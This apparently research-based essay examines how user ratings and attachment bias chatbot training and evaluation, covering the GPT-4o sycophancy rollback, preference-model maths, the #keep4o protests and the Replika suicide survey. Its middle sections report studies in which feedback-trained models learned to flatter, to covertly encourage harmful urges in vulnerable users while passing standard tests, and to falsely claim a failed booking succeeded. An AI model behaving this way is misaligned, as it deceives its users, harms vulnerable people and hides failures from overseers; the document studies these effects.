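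The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI measures thumbs ratings in such tests, among other things, and it had just trained the model to earn better ones. A rise in thumbs-up ratings would show that the training had worked, but not that the answers had improved. OpenAI's other measures, such as side-by-side preferences and usage, also depend heavily on what people enjoy. The staff's unease was the main evidence that didn't depend on users' enjoyment, and it was easy to discount because it wasn't quantified.

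The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophantic and annoying", according to *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025).

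Users' feedback helped cause the problem, but it also helped expose it, possibly because users rate replies one at a time and complain when they notice a pattern. Someone may enjoy praise for one business plan and realize only after sharing several more that the model praises them all. OpenAI similarly admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

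The case is good evidence that user approval can be a misleading signal in both training and launch decisions, but it is not evidence that attachment caused the approval. OpenAI did not report measuring attachment among the people whose ratings it used. It was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that part of its pre-launch checks. The ratings could have favoured flattery without any attachment, as they did in the experiments with agreeable chatbots.

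### How a preference model learns from choices

To see what attached raters could do to a model, it helps to know how their choices become a reward. A preference model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same message. It gives each answer a reward, r, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two rewards into the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

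This is the logistic function of the difference. The chance is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead, and 88% if A is two points ahead.

Training adjusts the rewards to fit the raters' choices by making the total loss as small as possible. For each pair of answers, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 1.20 if P is 30% and 0.36 if P is 70%. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's use of this method for the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

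Suppose raters compare an accurate answer with a warmer but less accurate one. For most raters, the accurate answer is better by 0.5 points, so they choose the warm one 38% of the time. Attached raters see the same difference in accuracy but add 1.5 points to the warm answer because they like how it feels. The warm answer is then one point ahead, and they choose it 73% of the time.

If attached raters supply 20% of the ratings, the warm answer wins about 45% of comparisons (0.8 × 38% + 0.2 × 73%), and the preference model still gives the accurate answer the higher reward. If they supply half, the warm answer wins 55% and gets the higher reward. The two answers get equal rewards when attached raters supply about 35% of the ratings.

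Attached users' influence depends on their share of the ratings, not their share of the users. If only 5% of users are attached but each rates 12 times as often as anyone else, they supply 39% of the ratings, and the warm answer wins. A company could then truthfully report that 95% of its users prefer accuracy, even though it had trained its model to favor warmth.

OpenAI did not explain how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward. Users rate a single reply rather than compare two, but this may matter little in practice. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one preference model on pairs of answers and another on single answers marked good or bad. The second was only about 3% less accurate at predicting which of two answers people preferred.

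### How training enlarges a small preference

A 55% preference sounds too slight to change a chatbot much. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show why it can. They analysed the standard form of this training, which raises the reward while keeping the model close to where it started. In the ideal case, the result is

new odds of the warm answer = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

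where the gap is the warm answer's reward minus the accurate one's, and β is how hard the training pushes. Take the raters from the example, a model that starts out giving each answer half the time, and a β of 10:

| Ratings from attached raters | Comparisons won by the warm answer | Reward gap | Warm answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | −0.50 | 1% |
| 20% | 45% | −0.21 | 11% |
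| 35% | 50% | about 0 | 51% |
| 50% | 55% | +0.22 | 90% |

Between the second row and the last, the warm answer's share of the comparisons rises by 10 percentage points, while its share of the trained model's answers rises by nearly 80. The value of β is only for illustration, and real training is messier, with limited data and several rewards at once. The effect is also much smaller if the model almost never gives the warm answer before training.

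Shapira and colleagues also tested how often real preference models score sycophantic replies higher. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available preference models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Training with a preference model that scores corrections higher on most questions can therefore still lead to a chatbot that agrees with users' mistakes on many others.

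Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the message also judges the reply, because that person may share the mistake, but they did not test this. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the message, whereas a paid rater often judges a stranger's conversation. A paid rater also has no history with the chatbot that might have made them fond of it.

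Attachment can also affect users' ratings in ways unrelated to agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy from bias caused by a rater's state. An attached user might prefer an affectionate reply to a plain one even when both disagree with her. Removing only the reward for agreement would leave that preference in place.

### When the model can tell who is rating

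The example pools everyone's ratings, which gives the majority some protection. But a chatbot's answers also depend on the conversation, and an attached user's messages often reveal the attachment. Training can then produce one way of answering people who write affectionately and another for everyone else. In conversations with affectionate users, the warm answer wins 73% of comparisons however few of these users there are, so the 35% crossover no longer protects them.

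Williams, Carroll and colleagues found a similar effect before the GPT-4o update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on feedback from simulated users, each played by a language model that scored the replies from 1 to 10. They used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.

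In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to drink, gamble, steal or do something else harmful. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging the urge. Background notes described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

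The model learned to target gameable users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In one variant, half of the users were gameable, and the only clue was that they liked red while the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, although a favourite colour is a much less obvious signal than calling a chatbot "my love". In another variant, the opening messages contained no clue, so the model had to infer from the rest of the conversation which users were gameable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

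The usual safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety examples made little difference in the therapy setting, even at up to 75% of the training data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but it backfired in one where the chatbot's booking tool kept failing. Instead of learning to claim that the booking had gone through, as it did without the filter, the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem when 2% of the therapy users were gameable, with the trained model scoring the same as the original.

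Williams and colleagues simulated their users and decided in advance that the gameable ones would reward harmful encouragement. The experiment therefore shows how such feedback affects training, but not how many attached people would give it. Quite possibly most would not, but the 2% result means that even a very small number could matter to the people concerned.

### Training on real users' reactions

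Meta has since published two accounts of training on feedback from its own users. In the first, Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart, the "Love" reaction. They used its predictions as a reward, along with helpfulness and safety rewards that came from expert raters. They fixed the helpfulness and safety weights at 0.7 and 0.3, varied only the weight on predicted hearts, and tested three versions on real users.

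| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Helpfulness fell by about 16% in the last version, although its weight had not changed. This makes OpenAI's explanation more believable, because a new reward can weaken the effect of an old one by training the model toward a different goal. Real users also gave this version more hearts, even though it did worse by the experts' standard. The increase was small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128.

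Users often sent hearts as they ended a conversation, so training on hearts had the side effect of teaching the model to say goodbye. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a person who had not tried to leave.

Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart, and these clustered in certain uses of the chatbot, including one that Han and colleagues call "AI bonding". To have enough examples to learn from, the researchers raised the proportion of hearts to 10% of the training data, which gave people who gave hearts far more influence on the reward than their share of the messages. The new versions' gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

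This comes closer than the GPT-4o case to showing the effect of attachment, but it doesn't establish it, because the researchers sorted conversations by subject and did not measure how users felt about the chatbot. A heart after a conversation about relationships may express devotion or only thanks.

In the second, more cautious account, Nie and colleagues built models to predict several user reactions to Meta's social chatbots and concluded that these signals were unsuitable as a direct reward. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and the researchers compared the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Users also seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, so the reward favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation,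 which means a preference model could score well by recognising the type of conversation rather than the quality of the reply.

Meta kept the thumbs-up predictions only as one of several scores for choosing which replies to train on. Its main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging reply. Meta then judged each new version by how much people used it. Paid annotators may remove the influence of attached raters, but they won't make a chatbot more accurate if the company asks them to judge something other than accuracy.

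### OpenAI's use of feedback since the rollback

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It had already said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

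That last change should help with flattery that soon becomes tiresome, but may not help with attachment. A user who has grown fond of a chatbot can be satisfied with it for years, whether or not its advice is good. Return visits are no better a measure. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, so rewarding return visits could favour many of the same replies as rewarding hearts.

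In August 2025, OpenAI said that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. This leaves open whether it still uses thumbs ratings as a reward, but users' preferences were still part of its training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the component that decides which GPT-5 model answers a question keeps learning from several signals, including how often users prefer a response and how often responses are correct.

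OpenAI's clearest change was to train GPT-5 directly against sycophancy, using a score of how sycophantic each reply was as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. If OpenAI used similar scoring for training and testing, some of this improvement may only mean that the model learned to write replies that score well, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

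Shapira and colleagues recommend a similar remedy, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. If the warm answer in the earlier example endorsed such a belief and attached raters supplied half of the ratings, the penalty would be 0.22, equal to the gap. Endorsements are hard to detect because people often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a neutral reply can look much like mild agreement.

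OpenAI had made less progress on attachment itself. In the same system card, OpenAI described emotional dependency as hard to measure, partly because it seemed rare. That October, the company reported working with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress and point people towards real-world support, and it created new test sets for the update. Such tests can improve how a model treats a dependent user, but they do not correct that user's ratings.

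User feedback continued to shape the model's personality. The forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* quotes an OpenAI announcement that it was making GPT-5 warmer, with touches such as "Good question", because people had found it too formal. OpenAI added that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, a check it had lacked in April. Testing whether the warmer model agreed with people more could not show whether those who asked for warmth had found GPT-5 less useful or simply missed the model they were used to.

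## Users' claims about the loss of GPT-4o, compared with tests

OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update, but GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced it and most users immediately lost access to the older model. Users began protesting within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Some described GPT-4o as a tool they needed for work, and others as a friend who had died. Their main claim about the models was that GPT-5 was colder and less understanding. Researchers have since tested some of these users' claims.

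OpenAI reversed its removal of GPT-4o within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these customers wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. It adjusted GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response, then permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice.

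By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That could still be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, as Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues note in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). Some users were still campaigning for GPT-4o in October 2026, when the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), described one campaigner's plan for OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that it would remain available without OpenAI having to run it.

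### Who protested, and why

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it in practical ways. One user mourned a companion called Rui, who they believed could not exist on any other model. Another had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and lost it without notice. Nearly 60% of the posts fitted none of Lai's ten categories of dependence. Lai's codebook also lists one-sided emotional bonds under practical dependence, which blurs the line between practical and emotional dependence.

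The posts came from 381 accounts. The ten most active accounts posted 28% of them, and one person posted 79 times. More than half of the accounts posted only once.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag until March 2026 and gathered 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. About 22,900 of these posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to the changes, and each could count toward at most two reasons.

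| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason (%) |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7 |
| Conversational style and quality of replies | 30.6 |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2 |
| No equal replacement | 28.2 |
| Wider social values, such as equal access | 25.2 |
| Personalised help and a shared working history | 11.4 |

The relationship was the most common reason, but only 37% of these posts were classified under it. More posts demanded that OpenAI explain itself or take responsibility than demanded the model back. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, classified the posts. Wu has so far checked only the classification of reasons, using 200 posts and one human coder, who agreed moderately well with a panel of five models.

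Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, found attachment in 78% of 74 Japanese posts from the first two days, compared with 38% of 76 English ones. Lai's English-only sample may therefore understate how much of the worldwide protest came from attachment.

These posts are a selective sample, since people who preferred GPT-5 or hardly noticed the change had no reason to write #keep4o. But the reaction extended beyond the hashtag. According to *Large Language Lovers* (2026), posts about model changes rose sharply in a Reddit community for people with AI companions after GPT-5's release, and posts sharing creative work fell.

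### Empathy scores for the old and new models

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, and expected the protesters to be right. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scripts, eight about mental health and six for an AI companion, on situations such as grief, panic attacks and a user trying to start a romance with the chatbot. Each script contained ten user messages, which stayed the same whatever the model replied. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini each went through every script five times, producing 2,100 replies in total. A language model then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six scales.

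| Scale | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.28 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.67 |

The difference in empathy was not significant, and the data were precise enough that a large advantage for GPT-4o on this scale would have shown up. If we treat the 70 conversations per model as independent, the published averages and spreads are consistent with anything from a lead of about 0.1 points for GPT-4o to a lead of about 0.3 for GPT-5-mini.

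GPT-5-mini was better at noticing danger. In a script where a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's average crisis score fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more willing to give advice that should have come from a professional. In the panic-attack script, it scored 7.64 for advice safety, compared with GPT-4o's 9.68. On these scores, protesters who found GPT-4o more careful were right about its advice but not about its handling of emergencies.

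Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more and that users remembered the best ones. They did not test this explanation, and their scores give it little support. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's. The scores for o4-mini varied more than either, but users did not campaign for it.

### What the empathy scores could have missed

The first author founded the company that sells the scoring product, EmpathyC, and nobody has yet validated its scores against human experts. This interest doesn't obviously favour either model, but it is a reason to want scores from another team. Model judges can also give higher scores to confident or apologetic phrases regardless of what a reply contains. All three models had a median empathy score of 9, close to the maximum, which leaves little room to distinguish an appropriate reply from one that a user would remember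 for years.

A bigger problem is that Keeman and Keeman did not test the models that most protesters were comparing. They tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had since updated in ChatGPT. For its successor, they used GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, but many protesters were paying customers with access to larger models.

Outsiders can no longer fix the first of these problems. Wu explains that OpenAI never released a permanent copy of the later GPT-4o, and in February 2026 removed that version from its API, the service developers use to run models from their own programs. 量子位 reported that OpenAI planned to withdraw the earliest copy from the API on 23 October 2026. OpenAI will remove GPT-4o's remaining copies on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

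Testing through the API can also give different results from testing in ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through the API and half on the ChatGPT website, with another model playing a user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Research assistants graded the replies. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the API as on the website. On the website, it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often.

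Part of this gap may exist because GPT-4o did not write some of the replies. Wu recounts that by late September 2025, ChatGPT could pass an emotional conversation to another model even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Users who complained that GPT-4o had stopped sounding like itself may therefore have been right.

On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, although GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply. A user could easily experience less flattery as coldness. Keeman and Keeman's scales did not measure flattery or tone. Every conversation also started with no history, so the test could not measure the loss of a year of shared jokes and memories.

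Other tests have given different results on which model handled emotional conversations better. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), GPT-4o scored 8.57 for empathic communication in simulated conversations and GPT-5.1 scored 11.27, a gap of about two standard deviations. GPT-4o gave more advice than GPT-5.1 and did less to encourage people to talk.

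But some evidence supports the complaints about GPT-5 itself. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 49 models on emotional support. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower (out of 10) than GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, at holding back advice when someone wanted to be heard. It gave unrequested advice nearly twice as often. Its average across nine qualities was only 0.32 points lower, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the change.

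Huang and colleagues relied on model judges and did not report this comparison for GPT-4o, so their evidence only indirectly suggests what some protesters may have meant by lost empathy. Someone who wants to talk about a bad day and gets a five-step plan may well call the reply unempathetic, even if it names their feelings correctly. Instructing GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem largely fixed this, and the later GPT-5.4 reversed most of the decline without that instruction. The complaint may therefore have been fair about GPT-5 but much less so about GPT-5.4.

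### Complaints about work and choice

An empathy score can't confirm or refute many of the other complaints. Some people had spent months learning how GPT-4o responded to their prompts and had built working routines around it. A new model can be better on average but worse for someone whose prompts suit the old one.

Some of these complaints are also easy to check. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who had relied on GPT-4o for sharp critiques of fiction and found that GPT-5 responded as if it had read a story it clearly hadn't. The user could tell because they knew what was in the story. Someone fond of GPT-4o might notice GPT-5's mistakes more quickly than GPT-4o's, but those mistakes are still real.

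Other users objected to losing the choice of model, an objection that would stand even if GPT-5 were better in every way. Lai searched the posts for words about lost choice and found that 27.7% of the posts containing them also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest. Posts with words about lost choice were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief and friendship. This suggests that anger at losing the choice was at least partly separate from attachment, although word searches miss a lot and can't show what caused the anger.

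Users also had reason to worry about continuity. OpenAI had shaped GPT-5.1 partly in response to their complaints, but it withdrew that model from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Anyone who had switched to GPT-5.1 when OpenAI retired GPT-4o had less than four weeks with it.

OpenAI and the protesters may have agreed about part of what changed. Wu notes that OpenAI listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. A user who missed the closeness could have described the difference accurately and disagreed only about whether it was an improvement.

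### What a user's word shows about safety

Some protesters also said that GPT-4o had protected them. One called it "my safe haven", and another said it had saved them from anxiety and depression. But a user who feels safe may not know how the model would respond in an emergency. Keeman and Keeman point out that a person in crisis cannot judge whether the model has detected the crisis.

How far such a statement should change an outsider's mind depends on how often people would make it if it were false. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

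odds after hearing it = odds before × (chance of hearing it if true ÷ chance of hearing it if false)

Suppose an outsider thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe for a particular user, and asks that user whether the model keeps them safe. Nobody has measured how often GPT-4o's users would say yes in each case, so the rates below are only illustrative.

| | Says yes if the model is safe | Says yes if it is unsafe | Chance it is safe after a yes | Chance it is safe after a no |
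|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattached user | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Attached user | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |

If a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, an unattached user's answer that it is safe multiplies the odds by 4 (80 ÷ 20), raising the probability that it is safe to 80%. The same answer from an attached user multiplies the odds by only 1.19 (95 ÷ 80), raising the probability to 54%. Attached users recognise a safe model more often than unattached users do, but most of them would also call an unsafe one safe.

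With these rates, when an attached user says the model is unsafe, the chance that it is safe falls to 20%, the same as when an unattached user says so. Attached users rarely criticise a model they love, so developers should take their criticism seriously.

Attachment to GPT-4o makes the people who missed it more likely to criticize GPT-5, whichever model is better. Similar complaints followed when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026. Fans called its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior, as Blake reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026). If some users object to every retirement, their objections are weak evidence that any particular successor is worse.

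### Many posts from one community

Even weak evidence adds up if it comes from independent witnesses. If ten attached users each said yes without influencing one another, the chance would rise to about 85%, but it would stay at 54% if one attached user said yes ten times.

Lai's sample falls somewhere between these cases. Statisticians have a standard correction for repeated answers from the same people:

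effective number = number of posts ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

ρ (rho) measures how similar one person's posts are to each other, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and m is the number of posts by the same account, averaged over all the posts. In Lai's data, m is about 20 because a few accounts posted so much. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,482 posts contain about as much information as 140 independent ones.

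This still assumes that different people posted independently, which is unlikely in a campaign. About 11% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about the campaign itself, including petitions and efforts to attract attention. Repetition helps show how many people care, but it adds little evidence about how the model behaves.

People whom GPT-4o had failed would also be unlikely to post under #keep4o, so nearly every post there would praise the model whether or not it was safe. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore about 1, and collecting more posts doesn't help determine whether the model was safe.

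### What a single case of harm can prove

Reports of harm can be more informative than reports of safety, because a model is safe only if serious failures are very rare. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 1,000, or several hundred people if several hundred thousand use it. There is still about a 90% chance that none of 100 randomly chosen users would have been seriously harmed. We would therefore be almost as likely to hear 100 sincere accounts of safety about this model as about a harmless one.

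One authentic transcript of a failure proves that the failure is possible, even if the conversation was unusual and many users are content. Kirgis and colleagues published an exchange in which GPT-4o encouraged a simulated user's suspicions about vaccines and offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about them. After writing the memo, it described the result as reading like a real leak.

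OpenAI faced eight lawsuits by February 2026 alleging that GPT-4o's affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). A chat log can establish what GPT-4o wrote to a person, but it takes more evidence to show that those words hurt them, because the log can't establish what they would have done without GPT-4o. The number of lawsuits also doesn't give a rate of harm, since many people who are harmed never sue and some who sue may be mistaken about the cause.

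In Keeman and Keeman's self-harm script, the scoring model rated GPT-4o as missing the teenager's crisis in two of five runs. Five runs are too few to measure how often it fails, since the true rate for that script could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Even 5% would be a lot of missed emergencies for a model that people turned to for comfort.

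## Replika and other companions evaluated through their users' reports

GPT-4o may have missed emergencies, but some users of companion apps say that a chatbot helped them through one. The best-known evidence concerns Replika, Luka's app in which users choose their companion's name, gender and clothing. Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika for *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024). Thirty of the students wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

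Users answered the survey in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and Replika has changed a great deal since. People still cite the survey as evidence that companion chatbots prevent suicide, but 30 users' accounts can't support such a broad claim.

### How the survey worked

The students were adults who had used Replika for more than a month. Maples and colleagues report that they recruited them by random email from a list of the app's users. One user posted an invitation that had come from Replika itself, according to 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* The survey took 40 to 60 minutes, and participants received a $20 gift card.

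Students completed two standard questionnaires on loneliness and social support. They could also answer thirteen open questions about what was happening in their lives, what they believed Replika was, how connected they felt to it and what it had done for them. The researchers labelled the answers with codes, cutting the list from about 100 to 30 as they read and later adding three. When they checked the codes on 35 more participants, they agreed with one another more than 80% of the time on every code they reported. This agreement shows that they read the answers consistently, but not that the students were right about what had helped them.

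| What students credited Replika with | Share of the 1,006 (%) |
|---|---|
| Being a friend or companion who was always available or didn't judge | 49.8 |
| Changing how they acted or thought | 23.6 |
| Giving support like a therapist's | 18.1 |
| Stopping a suicide attempt | 3.0 |
| None of these | 36.7 |

The same student could be counted in more than one row. The survey doesn't show how many students had been suicidal, so the 3% can't be read as the share of suicidal users whom Replika helped. The 30 students brought the subject up themselves, so others may have had the same experience without mentioning it. The article describes Replika both as halting suicidal thoughts and as preventing attempts. These are different outcomes, because a person can keep having such thoughts without acting on them.

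In describing this survey, Dolan credited the chatbot with the students' high social support, but the questionnaire measures how supported people feel in their lives generally.

### The critics and the reply

In November 2025, the same journal published a letter by Julia Zimmerman and Alejandro Ruiz, who objected that Maples and colleagues had taken Replika's account of itself at face value and left out how Luka marketed the app and how people used it. Zimmerman's research group at the University of Vermont summarised the letter in SOCKS's *Dr. Julia Zimmerman Response Featured in npj Mental Health Research*.

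Many people used Replika for romance or sex. The article says that Replika was not programmed to initiate intimate relationships in 2021, but *Nature's Folly* (2024) points out that Luka was already selling romantic relationships as a paid feature in December 2020. *Nature's Folly* comes from The Luddite, an anticapitalist technology blog whose writers were behind the letter.

The blog later reprinted the researchers' reply and answered it in *A reply to Maples et al.'s reply to our reply* (2026). Maples and colleagues said that advertisements can't reliably show who the users were, and that their own sample was 50% male and 37% female. They also said they had communicated with Replika only to get information needed for ethics approval. Critics had raised the first author's education company as well, and the researchers said it had no financial connection to the research. The Luddite objects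 that the company sells AI tutoring to students, and so could benefit from good news about chatbots and students. An *Author Correction* (2024) names a Stanford institute as the study's funder.

The gender figures partly contradict the critics' picture of Replika's users as lonely young men, but they don't show what the students used the app for. The 30 accounts could still be true if the use was romantic, since a romantic companion could also help someone through a bad night. But romantic use would limit whom the results apply to. A university that gave Replika to lonely students who had never wanted a virtual partner couldn't expect the same reports.

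The Luddite also suggests that some of the 30 were joking. A few may have been, but the blog has no direct evidence, and 23% of the 30 described feeling depressed, compared with 6% of the other students. The answers are not public, so outsiders can't easily check. The Luddite's author asked Maples for the data in February 2024 and reports receiving no reply.

### Why 30 sincere accounts don't show that Replika prevents suicide

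The survey left out anyone who had quit Replika within a month or had died. Suppose the app helps 30 new users through a crisis and makes a crisis worse for another 30, who all delete it within a month. A survey of those who stayed would find 30 grateful users and none of the 30 who were harmed.

Users who like an app are also more likely to spend an hour answering questions about it. The Luddite calls spending that hour for $20 irrational, but many of the students earned less than $20,000 a year, and the money may have attracted some who had no strong feelings about Replika. More than a third credited it with none of the benefits in the table, so not everyone in the sample was an enthusiast.

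The survey also had no comparison group of people who didn't use Replika. Maples and colleagues compared the 30 students with the other 976, who all used it too. Suicidal thoughts often pass without an attempt, so someone who had them while using the chatbot can't observe what would have happened without it. Suppose each of the 30 would have had a 10% chance of attempting suicide without Replika. Even if it prevented every attempt, that would be about three, and none of the 30 could know whether they were among the people it stopped.

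It is also unclear how much of any benefit came from the chatbot itself. Replika referred users who mentioned suicide, depression or abuse to crisis lines, and clinical psychologists had written some of its replies. A student who credits the companion may have been helped as much by the person who answered the crisis line. Even when a chatbot does help, the benefit need not come from the friendliness that creates attachment. In the UK trials, a month with a friendlier version improved people's wellbeing no more than a month with a colder one.

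People who repeat the result tend to leave out these limits. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* takes the 3% as a sign that chatbots work mainly by relieving loneliness and helping people manage their emotions, which the survey did not test. The Luddite quotes a podcast host who, while interviewing Luka's chief executive, spoke of reducing suicides by 25% or more, a figure the survey does not support.

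Luka's sign-up screens cite the study as showing that Replika stimulates human relationships and does not displace them. In the survey, about 23% of students reported stimulation, 8% (roughly 80 people) said the app had displaced some of their human contact, and most reported neither.

### One person reporting both the bond and the benefit

The 30 students were more likely than the others to see Replika as human-like. Because they were surveyed only once, we can't tell whether seeing it that way made them more willing to credit it with saving them, or whether being helped made it seem more human.

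Of the 30, 47% also described support like a therapist's, compared with about 17% of the rest. Some of that gap may reflect how much each student wrote, because the researchers coded free text and longer answers gave them more to code.

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, came closer to separating the rater's effect on the ratings from the chatbot's. They surveyed 303 people about their own AI companions, then had 110 of them talk once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot called Study Bot. Participants' views of their own companions strongly predicted their views of Study Bot, and the two sets of views began to converge from the third week.

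Everyone in the study by Hwang and colleagues talked to the same chatbot, Study Bot, so differences in how people saw it must have come largely from the people themselves or from how they steered the conversation. A glowing report about a companion may therefore depend a good deal on the person writing it. But about a quarter of the participants dropped out, and if those who disliked Study Bot were the ones who left, their departure alone would produce some convergence. Participants rated qualities such as how much agency the chatbot seemed to have, but the study did not test whether they carried over a mistaken belief about accuracy.

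### Harms that feel like help

Few of the students volunteered complaints about Replika. One felt dependent on it for their mental health, two disliked its sexual conversations, and five worried that paid upgrades could make its support unaffordable. Maples and colleagues found no clear pattern of harm.

Other researchers have found more harm when they asked about it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 47.1% reported at least one chatbot-related harm and 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The adolescents were younger than the students and used different chatbots, so the rates aren't comparable. But researchers will probably hear of fewer harms if they wait for people to mention them than if they ask.

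People also described harms on Replika's forums before the student survey was published. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) studied harms from emotional dependence on the app. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, they found that several things could encourage dependence, including the companion's intense needs and demands. A user may take such demands as proof that the companion cares.

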